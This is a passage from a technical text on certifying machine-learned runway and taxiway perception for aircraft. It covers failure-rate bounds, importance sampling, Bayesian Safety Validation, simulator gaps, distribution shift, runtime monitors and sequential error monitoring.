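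Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask only whether the risk in the first phase of limited operation is acceptable, rather than trying to prove the final requirement in advance. A safe record in that phase then helps justify the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with 30,000 failure-free approaches has a 99 percent chance of completing the next 300 without a failure. But the risks of successive phases add up. Without stronger prior evidence, the same formula gives the system only a 1 percent chance of reaching three million approaches without a failure.

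### Redundancy and independence

A backup lowers the reliability that the learned component has to achieve. In Xwing's design, satellite navigation and a radio landing system also supply the aircraft's position. If the camera system fails in one approach in 10,000, the backups together fail in one in 100,000, and these failures are independent, all the systems fail together in one approach in a billion (10⁻⁹). Demonstrating the two rates separately takes 30,000 and 300,000 approaches, while demonstrating the combined rate directly would take three billion.

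The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, so the system fails when at least two are wrong. If each program fails independently on one input in a million, the probability that two or more fail on a given input is about $3\times10^{-12}$. At one input per second, the system fails with a probability of about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent per hour.

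Separate development teams do not guarantee independence. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply harder than others. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input $x$. Two versions developed without any contact both fail with probability

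$$\mathbb E[h^2]=\big(\mathbb E[h]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(h),$$

which exceeds the product of their failure rates whenever the difficulty varies. If two runway networks each fail in 1 percent of foggy approaches and never otherwise, and 1 percent of approaches are foggy, each has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. They fail together in 10⁻⁶ of approaches, a hundred times as often as under independence.

Testing can't establish independence at these levels either. Suppose, as Butler and Finelli do, that each version fails once in 10,000 hours and that two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely contain no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would compute a system failure rate of $3\times10^{-8}$ per hour, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

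Sensors that work on different physical principles are a better basis for the argument than two networks looking through the same windscreen, since fog doesn't affect satellite signals. A team can also avoid the assumption of independence by using

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=\Pr(\text{backup fails})\times\Pr(\text{camera fails}\mid\text{backup fails}).$$

Testing the camera system in conditions where the backup fails, for example near sources of radio interference, gives an estimate of how often the camera system fails when the backup has failed. If the backup fails in 10⁻⁵ of approaches, 30,000 error-free approaches in such conditions would support a joint failure rate of about 10⁻⁹. The test approaches have to represent all the causes of backup failure in the right proportions, and some causes may be unknown.

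Littlewood and Strigini conclude that designers should avoid relying on software for extreme reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which did not allow claims that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand.

### Importance sampling

In a simulator, engineers can choose the conditions and concentrate on those in which the system is likely to fail. Importance sampling corrects the result for this choice. Engineers draw inputs from a distribution $Q$, the proposal, instead of the operating distribution $P$, and weight each failure by how much more or less common its input is in operation:

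$$R_P(f)=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\Big[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf 1_f(x)\Big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1_f(x_i).$$

Stratified test sets use the same correction for oversampled conditions.

Suppose a detector fails only when low sun and haze coincide, which happens in one approach in 10,000, and that it fails in half of those approaches. Its failure rate is $5\times10^{-5}$, so 1,000 ordinary simulated approaches would probably contain no failures. The engineers instead sample from a proposal in which half of the approaches have low sun and haze. About 250 of 1,000 runs then fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, which is the correct $5\times10^{-5}$. Its standard error is about 5 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need almost seven million runs for the same precision.

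Now suppose that the detector also fails whenever there is fresh snow beside the runway, which happens in one approach in 1,000, and that nobody has noticed. The proposal includes such snow in only one run in 100,000. In 99 percent of tests, none of the 1,000 runs has snow, and the engineers still report a failure rate of about $5\times10^{-5}$ with a standard error of 5 percent. The true rate is 21 times as high. In the remaining 1 percent of tests, a snowy run with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10 percent. The estimator is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but a team that runs the test once will almost certainly get a misleading answer. If the proposal excluded snow completely, the estimator would be biased.

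The calculated standard error doesn't show whether the runs missed a failure region, because it depends only on the runs that took place. A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs, say a tenth, from $P$. No weight can then exceed 10, so one run can't dominate the estimate. But 100 runs from $P$ would still miss the snow about nine times in ten. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure known failure regions, but it does little to rule out others.

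### Bayesian Safety Validation step by step

The best proposal distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation, but constructing it requires already knowing where the failures are. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that learns this as the test proceeds. It treats the system as a black box that passes or fails at each setting of a few parameters.

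1. Engineers choose the parameters, such as glide slope and distance to the runway, and write down their operating distribution $P(x)$.
2. The algorithm fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the probability $s(x)$ of a failure at every setting. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings give similar results and also provides an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ that grows with the distance from tested settings.
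3. The algorithm picks three new settings, each by a different rule.
4. The simulator renders an image for each setting, the network processes it, and the algorithm adds the results to its data and refits the surrogate.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 a chosen number of times, the algorithm computes the failure probability from the surrogate.

The first of the three settings serves exploration. At iteration $t$, the algorithm maximizes

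$$\sigma(x)\,P(x)^{1/(\alpha t)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. It begins with uncertain settings that are common in operation. As $t$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, and rare settings get their turn.

The second setting refines the boundary between success and failure. The algorithm maximizes

$$\big[s(x)\,(1-s(x))+\lambda\,\sigma(x)\big]\,P(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}.$$

The product $s(1-s)$ is largest where the surrogate predicts a failure probability of one half. The constant $\lambda$, which Moss and colleagues set to 0.1, gives some weight to uncertainty. The third setting is a random draw, in proportion to $P(x)$, from the region where the surrogate predicts failure.

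To obtain the failure probability, the algorithm lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two parameters and computes

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i P(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[s(x_i)\ge 0.5]}{\sum_i P(x_i)}.$$

This is the share of operation that falls inside the predicted failure region. The 250,000 grid points need no further simulation because the formula uses the surrogate rather than the network.

On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimate was within 1 percent of the true value after 999 runs. Moss and colleagues also compared several versions of the algorithm on one of these problems, which has two separate failure regions, allowing each version 90 runs. The average error was 4 percent with all three rules and 25 percent without exploration. It was 94 percent with boundary refinement alone, since a search that follows the edge of one region may never find the other.

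### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues then applied the algorithm to Xwing's runway detector, using images from the flight simulator X-Plane. Glide slope followed a normal distribution with mean 3 degrees and standard deviation 0.5 degrees, and distances ranged up to 4 nautical miles, with shorter ones more likely. A run counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway. After 333 iterations and 999 runs, the algorithm had found 571 failures, where ordinary sampling would have found about six. The estimated failure probability was $5.8\times10^{-3}$.

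Durand and colleagues used the same method in their example of a certification argument, but deliberately stopped after 33 iterations of three runs each, 99 runs in total. They also assumed a narrower spread of glide slopes and a wider spread of distances, yet they report the same estimate of $5.8\times10^{-3}$. Neither paper explains how different distributions and a tenth of the runs led to the same figure, so it is best to treat the number as an illustration.

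The estimate is 58 times the permitted 10⁻⁴, which let Durand and colleagues demonstrate what an applicant could do next. They suggest three remedies.

The applicant could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. Durand and colleagues say this would meet the requirement but give no new estimate. Under their distance distribution, about 18 percent of the probability lies beyond 2 miles. For the failure rate within 2 miles to be 10⁻⁴, more than 98 percent of the failure probability would have to lie beyond that distance. That is possible, because distant runways are small and hard to see, but the applicant would have to run the algorithm again to find out. The aircraft would also have to fly for longer without the camera.

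The applicant could instead improve the network in the regions where it fails. The third suggestion is to check the surrogate and the simulator against real flights at settings the algorithm selects.

The comparison with the target is doubtful in any case, because each run tests one image, while the requirement applies to a whole approach. A detector that always failed beyond 3.9 miles would fail on very little of the distribution but would miss images in every approach.

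Two parameters also leave out most of what varies in operation. Durand and colleagues chose two so that they could plot the results, and both papers name others, including roll angle, time of day and location. In a NASA and Boeing study, *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues searched for failures of a network that steers an aircraft along the runway using a camera on the wing. The network performed well in simulated runs between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., but its success rate dropped sharply after that, apparently because the wing's shadow then fell on the runway. A search that varied only the aircraft's position and heading at 9 a.m. would have missed this.

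### An estimate or a bound?

For a network that always gives the same output for the same input, Bayesian Safety Validation produces an estimate without a confidence level. The surrogate may be wrong between the tested settings, and the binomial formulas don't apply because the algorithm selects which settings to test. The surrogate provides an uncertainty, but it depends on how similar nearby settings are assumed to be, and the final formula doesn't use it.

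Moss and colleagues give a 99 percent interval only for systems whose outputs are random. It uses weighted results from the system itself:

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \hat R\pm2.58\sqrt{\sum_i \bar w_i^{\,2}\,(y_i-\hat R)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $w_i=P(x_i)/Q(x_i)$, and $\bar w_i$ is the weight divided by the sum of all weights. This interval is a normal approximation, and like the standard error in the snow example it can be narrow when the search has missed a failure region.

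A team can use the surrogate in a valid bound by freezing it and running a fresh random test. The team assumes that the network always fails inside the predicted failure region and calculates that region's probability from $P$. It then draws random settings from the predicted safe region. If 999 such runs contain no failure, the network fails in at most 0.3 percent of the safe region, with 95 percent confidence. For the runway detector, the predicted failure region has a probability of 0.58 percent, so the total bound would be about 0.9 percent. An ordinary random sample of 999 runs with six failures would give a bound of 1.2 percent, so the search improves the bound only a little at this failure rate.

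It also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed at the required rate. If developers shrank the predicted failure region to a probability of $5\times10^{-5}$, they would still need about 60,000 error-free runs in the safe region to keep the total below $10^{-4}$. An ordinary random sample needs 30,000 if the improved network never fails, which takes a little over eight hours at one second per run. Ordinary sampling also needs no more runs when engineers add weather, time of day and airports, whereas a grid with 500 values for each of four parameters has over 62 billion points. For a target of $10^{-4}$ in a fast simulator, ordinary sampling is the better way to obtain a bound, and Bayesian Safety Validation is most useful for finding and describing failures during development. Bayesian Safety Validation has the greatest advantage when each run is slow or expensive, but the random test that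 would turn its estimate into a bound is then impractical.

### The gap between simulated and real images

A bound from simulated images applies only to simulated flight. Engineers can extend it to real flight, as they would to flight hardware, by adding an upper limit on $D$, the probability that the network succeeds on a simulated image but fails on the corresponding real one. To estimate $D$, they can fly real approaches, record the aircraft's position and the conditions, render the same views in the simulator, and run the network on both sets of images. If 300 independent approaches show no such disagreement, $D$ is at most 1 percent per approach, with 95 percent confidence. The bound on the real failure rate is then about 1 percent, even if three billion simulated approaches have shown that the simulated failure rate is below 10⁻⁹. Lowering the limit on $D$ to 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000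 real approaches, which is enough to bound the real failure rate directly, without the simulator.

Further simulation therefore can't lower the bound below the level that real flights support, unless engineers add an assumption about the simulator, such as that the real failure rate is at most ten times the simulated one in every condition. Flight data can make this assumption plausible where failures are common enough to count. For failure rates of 10⁻⁷, engineers would have to extrapolate, which Butler and Finelli warn against for independent software versions.

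Moss and colleagues call validating the simulator an important research problem. Like Durand and colleagues, they propose flying some of the settings the algorithm has tested, where this is safe, and comparing the results. Settings near the predicted failure boundary are a demanding check, because small differences between real and simulated images are most likely to change the result there. A few flights can reveal a poor simulator, but they can't show that a simulator is accurate to the required precision. Even matching results at 30 randomly chosen settings would only show that simulation and flight disagree in less than about 10 percent of cases. Pilots also can't safely fly the most dangerous settings, so the simulator remains unchecked for those.

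Sampling calculations do not account for the chance that the analysis itself is wrong. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. Suppose an analysis gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits some condition and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The average failure rate is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Better evidence about the simulator would lower this average, but more simulated flights would not change it.

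## When operating inputs differ from the description

A bound from real images avoids the doubts about simulators, but it applies only to the input distribution that the team sampled. An airline can change the distribution its aircraft encounter by adding a foggy airport to its timetable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a runway detector errs on 5 percent of images in fog and 0.1 percent of all others, and that fog makes up 2 percent of the test mix. The error rate on this mix is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001, or 0.00198. A test on 50,000 independent images would find about 99 errors and give an upper limit of 0.0023 at 95 percent confidence.

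If fog makes up 10 percent of operation, the error rate in service is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0059, which is three times the rate under the test mix and well above the limit. The rate rises because fog is more common in operation than in the test mix. The network handles fog as well as before, and the calculation is correct.

### Bounds that allow for a limited shift

A bound on the error rate $R_Q$ under the operating distribution $Q$ requires a limit on how far $Q$ can be from the test distribution $P$.

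If the team knows which conditions matter, it can limit their shares. Let $U_k$ be the upper limit on the error rate in condition $k$, and let $W$ contain every mix of conditions that the team considers possible. Then

$$R_Q\le\max_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k U_k .$$

To find the worst mix, the team gives each condition its minimum share and assigns the rest to the conditions with the highest error limits first, up to their maximum shares. In the example, the 1,000 fog images contain 50 errors and the other 49,000 images contain 49, so the error limits are 6.5 percent in fog and 0.13 percent elsewhere, each at 97.5 percent confidence. The overall limit is 0.77 percent if fog never exceeds 10 percent of operation, and 1.1 percent if it can reach 15 percent. This calculation assumes that the error rate within each condition stays the same. If the new airport has thicker fog, in which the detector errs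 on 20 percent of images, the operating error rate is about 2.1 percent with fog at 10 percent of operation, and the bound fails even though the share of fog is within its assumed range.

A team that can't list the conditions can instead cap how much more common any image becomes. If $Q(x)\le c\,P(x)$ for every image, then

$$R_Q=\sum_x \mathbf 1_f(x)\,Q(x)\;\le\; c\sum_x \mathbf 1_f(x)\,P(x)=c\,R_P .$$

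Fog is five times as common in operation as in the test, so $c = 5$ and the bound is 0.0099. The bound is higher than the true value of 0.0059 because it allows for every error becoming five times as common, including those in clear air.

The same cap applies to subpopulations, because a group with share $\alpha$ of the test mix has a density ratio of at most $1/\alpha$. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) treats the smallest share at which performance is still acceptable as a certificate of robustness. If the error rate on the whole mix is at most 0.0023, any group that makes up at least 23 percent of the mix has an error rate of at most 0.01.

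The ratio has no finite cap when operation includes images that could not occur in the test mix, such as those of a newly built runway. If a share $\eta$ of operating images have a ratio above $c$, the bound becomes $c\,R_P+\eta$.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of images. The images on which the network errs are one such set, so

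$$R_Q\le R_P+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)| .$$

In the example, the distance is 0.08 and the bound is 0.082, about 14 times the true rate. The bound includes the full 0.08 in case the network errs on every one of the additional 8 percent of images, and a more accurate network would not reduce this amount.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a tighter bound from the Hellinger distance $H$, where $H^2=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$. It works for any network. With $s=1-(1-H^2)^2$, their formula for right-or-wrong scores simplifies to

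$$R_Q\le R_P+s(1-2R_P)+2\sqrt{s(1-s)R_P(1-R_P)} .$$

Here $s$ is 0.032, so the limit would be 3.2 percent even for a network that never erred under $P$. The next table applies each bound to the example and to a network with a tenth as many errors in both conditions.

| Assumption about the shift | Limit for the example | Limit with a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fog is at most 10% of operation | 0.0059 | 0.00059 |
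| No image becomes more than 5 times as common | 0.0099 | 0.00099 |
| Hellinger distance at most 0.127 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

(The limits use the true error rates under the test mix, so they leave out sampling error.)

For a permitted error rate of 10⁻⁴, the total variation distance would have to be below 10⁻⁴. Just measuring the share of fog with a standard error of 10⁻⁴ would take about two million independent images. A range of mixes or a capped ratio is therefore much more useful than a distance for rare errors.

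### What unlabelled flights can show

Trial flights and early service produce many unlabelled images. These can show how often fog or a low sun occurs, and how often the network reports a runway. For example, if 40 of 400 independent approaches are foggy, then with 95 percent confidence, fog affects at most about 13 percent of approaches.

Unlabelled images don't show how often the network is wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy after every kind of shift. It contrasts two common assumptions, covariate shift and label shift, and a method that is correct under one is wrong under the other. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the right answer for each kind of image does not. Under label shift, the frequency of each right answer changes, but images with a given answer look the same as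 before.

Suppose a network reports a runway whenever it finds a bright stripe. Half of the test images contain a runway, and a stripe appears in 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the others, so the error rate is 6 percent. In service, the share of images with a stripe rises from 46 to 72.4 percent. Under label shift, 80 percent of images now contain a runway and the error rate is 8.4 percent, whereas under covariate shift the error rate is 4.1 percent. The unlabelled images fit both explanations equally well.

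Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that real changes often violate both assumptions and that nobody can verify them. The safer course is to label a random sample of the new images. For a landing system, engineers can calculate these labels from flight records, as they can for the test set.

### Monitors that reject doubtful images

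A runtime monitor can compare the flight conditions or the image with what the developers expected, and reject some images that the network is likely to get wrong. For example, it can reject an image much darker than any in the training set. But as Cima and colleagues point out, an image can pass such a check and still come from a different distribution, because the check summarizes the image with a few numbers that leave out most of what it shows. Brightening a dark image beforehand can let it pass the check, but doesn't restore the lost detail.

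A network can also predict the uncertainty of each output, and a consistency check can compare its outputs with one another or with known geometry. Valentin and colleagues combined both methods in their 2025 study of vision-based landing, which Airbus's A³ unit supported. They used 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images from LARD, the public collection of runway images, and cropped each to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. For each runway corner, the network predicts a position and a standard deviation in each direction. Training penalizes large errors, especially when the predicted uncertainty is small.

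To locate a corner, the network assigns a weight to every part of the image and takes the weighted average position. With this design, three standard networks had mean errors of 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 pixels for a conventional output layer. The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest widening them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. All these figures are probably optimistic for new airports, because the random split of the images could put the same runway in both the training and validation sets.

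The consistency check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns. The system finds the position and attitude that fit best, calculates where the corners should then appear, and divides each remaining discrepancy by its predicted standard deviation. If the errors are independent and normal and the uncertainties are right, the sum $T$ of the squared results follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, so

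$$\Pr(T>t)=e^{-t/2}.$$

Rejecting images with $T$ above 13.8 would give one false alarm in 1,000. If the true errors were 20 percent larger than predicted, there would be about eight. (The algorithm as printed rejects an image when the probability density of $T$ is high, which would reject the best fits. The accompanying text describes the check correctly.)

Valentin and colleagues tested the check by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place, imitating a mistake the network sometimes makes. The values of $T$ for these faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check detects that one fault. But the fit absorbs any error that looks like a different position or attitude, and such errors span six of the eight dimensions in which the coordinates can be wrong. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the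 corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors at all.

### Counting the errors that get through

A team doesn't need a separate detection rate for the monitor to bound the error rate of the complete system. It can freeze the network and the monitor, run both on the test set, and count only the wrong outputs that the monitor accepts. With $a(x)=1$ for an accepted image and 0 for a rejected one, the share of all images that are wrong and accepted is

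$$R_{\text{acc}}=\sum_x a(x)\,\mathbf 1_f(x)\,P(x).$$

Dividing by the share of accepted images gives the error rate among accepted images.

Suppose the monitor accepts 9,000 of 10,000 independent images, and five of those outputs are wrong. The exact binomial formula gives upper bounds of 0.13 percent on the error rate among accepted images and 10.6 percent on the rejection rate, each at 97.5 percent confidence. The team must choose the monitor's threshold using data other than these 10,000 images. Multiplying the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate on artificial faults would not give a valid bound, because the monitor may be much worse at catching the network's real errors than at catching artificial faults.

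The rejection rate matters because a monitor that rejects every image lets no errors through. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured both the rejection rate and the errors let through for a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach cone. Another compared four image statistics, such as brightness, with those of the training images. A third checked whether values inside the network resembled those for earlier correct detections. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

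| Monitor | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | All rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the share of accepted images with wrong outputs roughly in half, but rejecting 40.8 percent of images at random would have reduced it to 12.0 percent. The first two monitors barely distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, and only the one that checks internal values performs clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

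The detector was also tested on images with artificial fog. In light fog, it was wrong on 24.2 percent of images. The monitor of image statistics rejected 40 percent of the light-fog images, and the detector was wrong on 25.5 percent of the rest. In the densest fog, the monitor prevented most errors, but only by rejecting 95 percent of images.

Rejections can also cause failures. Pai's sign detector needs six detections in 12 images. If it misses 10 percent of images and a monitor rejects 10 percent of its correct detections, the system has no detection in 19 percent of images. Even if the images are independent, it then overlooks about 0.29 percent of signs, 14 times the budget. The aircraft also needs a safe response to a rejection. Cima and colleagues note that braking is a simple response for a taxiing aircraft, but that stopping on a runway may be dangerous. They add that a monitor capable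 of detecting every unsafe situation may be as hard to verify as the network, and that even a perfect monitor wouldn't guarantee that the network does its job.

### Why nobody can bound detection of the unfamiliar

Developers often report how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. Such a rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs occur and how often. If $U(x)$ is their distribution, the detection rate is

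$$D_U=\sum_x \big(1-a(x)\big)\,U(x).$$

A test set of unfamiliar images supports a bound on the monitor's detection rate only for the distribution that produced the set. If the monitor accepts all images of one unfamiliar kind, its detection rate is zero on a distribution containing only that kind. In the experiments of Dario and colleagues, the monitor of image statistics rejected 99.8 percent of images with the mildest added noise, but only 19 percent of those with a medium frosted-glass blur. The combined rejection rate would depend on how many images of each kind the testers had made.

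The same limitation applies to the monitor that Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). They broke down a runway network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns and trained a monitor to look for about 34 of them, mostly patterns that occur about equally often in images from all four sources in their data. The monitor gave a randomly chosen runway image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one 96 percent of the time. The images without a runway were crops from the same pictures, so this result is little evidence of how the monitor would handle roads, rivers or a dirty lens. The 96 percent figure would also be possible if 4 percent of the empty crops scored higher than every runway image, in which case any threshold that rejected those crops would also reject all the runways.

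Better algorithms can't remove the need for assumptions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible in several settings, but also identifies practical conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

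A team can avoid the problem by estimating an upper limit on how often unfamiliar images occur and assuming the monitor catches none of them. If people examine 3,000 independent operational images and find nothing unfamiliar, then at 95 percent confidence, unfamiliar images make up at most 0.1 percent of those seen in operation. The team can then add 0.001 to its bound. This works only for differences that people can recognise, and only while operating conditions stay as they were when the aircraft recorded the images.

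### Tests that run throughout service

Operators can also keep checking the error rate after the system enters service. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work well because the chance of a false alarm grows with each repetition. If the months are independent, a monthly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a sequential test instead. After each new labelled image, the test computes a lower limit on the operating error rate. It raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper limit from the original test plus a chosen tolerance. The lower limits hold at all times simultaneously, so if the error rate stays acceptable, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. The operator can also compare the lower limit directly with a fixed requirement.

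When each output is scored as right or wrong, a simple version of the test keeps a running score. Let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted error rate and $q$ a higher rate that the operator wants to detect. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by $q/\varepsilon$ after each error and by $(1-q)/(1-\varepsilon)$ after each correct output. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches $1/\delta$. If the probability of an error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, regardless of earlier results, the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$.

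In the fog example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0023 and $q$ is 0.0059. Each error multiplies the score by about 2.6, and each correct output multiplies it by 0.9964. With $\delta = 0.05$, the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the airline flies in the foggier mix from the start, reaching that score takes 1,500 to 2,000 images on average. With one image from each approach, to keep the errors independent, the test would take about a month at 400 approaches a week. If the limit were 10⁻⁴ and the error rate tripled, the test would take 23,000 to 32,000 images, or more than a year.

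A long period of good performance delays the alarm. After 10,000 images from the original mix, the score would typically be so low that an alarm would take about 9,000 more images. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every image and raising an alarm when any of them does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ images. Guaranteeing an average of 100,000 images between false alarms requires a $\delta$ of 10⁻⁵, and detecting the change in the fog example then takes about 6,000 images, regardless of when it happens.

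Testing a system's errors instead of its inputs avoids alarms about harmless changes. When Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of fog to small photographs, only the densest consistently made predictions significantly worse. On handwritten digits, the most harmful change was a sideways shift, which hardly matters to a human reader.

The test needs labels, however. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of true labels needed by having a second network label the remaining images. They estimate the error rate from these artificial labels and use a few true labels to correct the bias, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the second network's quality. In their image experiment, each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and the true error rate crossed the limit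 at step 600. Their test, which allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for true labels alone. The unlabelled images therefore shortened the delay by only a fifth. A method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that uses no labels never raised the alarm.

The labelled images must also be a random sample of those seen in operation. If engineers label images only from flights that pilots complain about, the estimated error rate will be too high. If they label images only from flights with a good satellite signal, they may miss errors that occur when the backup is also unavailable.

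### After an alarm

An alarm means the bound has probably stopped holding, but it doesn't show why. The operator should first restrict the system to conditions where the evidence for its performance is still strong, or switch it off and use the backup. Engineers can then compare the recent images with the test set, condition by condition. If fog has become more common but the error rate in fog is unchanged, they can recalculate the bound using the new share of each condition and check whether it still meets the requirement. If the error rate within a condition has risen, they need new test images from that condition.

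If the developers retrain the network, perhaps on the images that raised the alarm, they need a fresh test set from the new mix.

The test limits false alarms but not missed ones, so the lack of an alarm is not evidence that the bound still holds. To claim that it does, an operator has to compute an upper limit on the error rate from the service data. A limit of 0.0023 at 95 percent confidence requires about 1,300 independent labelled images without an error, and more if there are any errors.

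## From image error rates to the safety of a whole manoeuvre

A perception system's inputs change with fog or a new airport and, if the system steers the aircraft, with its own errors. If a network estimates that a taxiing aircraft is a metre left of its true position, the controller steers right, and the next image shows the taxiway from a new position, where the network may be less accurate. A low error rate per image therefore doesn't make a taxi run or a landing safe. Neither Pai's 6-of-12 rule, which only triggers a warning, nor the Kalman filter simulation by Balduzzi and colleagues, in which the aircraft followed a fixed path, includes this feedback.

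### Drifting into harder images

Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway's centre line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) sorted the distances into five positions and tested the network on 11,108 images.

| True position | Images | Correct | Reported as centred |
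|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

The network is most accurate on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there. If the aircraft drifts away, further errors become more likely. Retraining the network or adjusting the controller changes how often the aircraft is off-centre, and therefore the distribution of images the network receives. Images recorded while a human pilot stays near the centre line come from yet another distribution.

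The direction of an error matters as well as its size, since one error steers the aircraft back to the centre and another steers it off the edge. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, starts from this difference when designing perception systems. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, cut collision risk by 37 percent by training an aircraft-detection network to avoid the riskiest errors in particular.

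### A taxi run with three states

In an example with invented numbers, an aircraft can be at the centre of the taxiway, at its edge or off it, and the controller acts on 100 images in a run. At the centre, a wrong estimate moves the aircraft to the edge. At the edge, a correct estimate returns it to the centre and a wrong one takes it off the taxiway. The network is wrong on 0.2 percent of images at the centre and 10 percent at the edge.

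About 0.2 percent of the images in such runs come from the edge, so the error rate per image is 0.22 percent. If that rate applied everywhere, two errors in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway in about 0.05 percent of runs (99 × 0.0022²). With the actual rates, 2.0 percent of runs fail, 40 times as many.

If the network erred on 90 percent of edge images, the error rate per image would rise only to 0.38 percent, but 16 percent of runs would fail. A test set of 2,000 images from normal runs would probably contain about four edge images, too few to measure the error rate on them.

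### From test images to a bound on failed runs

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities and calculate how often a run could fail.

1. Engineers divide the possible positions and the possible estimates into cells.
2. They place the system in each position cell, collect images and count how often the network returns each estimate. They then compute an exact binomial interval for the probability of each estimate. With $N$ possible estimates, each end of an interval gets a failure probability of $\alpha/2N$, so all the intervals for one position cell hold together with confidence $1-\alpha$.
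3. From the known controller and the known motion of the vehicle, they work out which cells it can reach next, given its current cell and the estimate. There may be several, because a cell contains many exact positions.
4. A program called a model checker finds the worst failure probability that the intervals and the possible moves allow.

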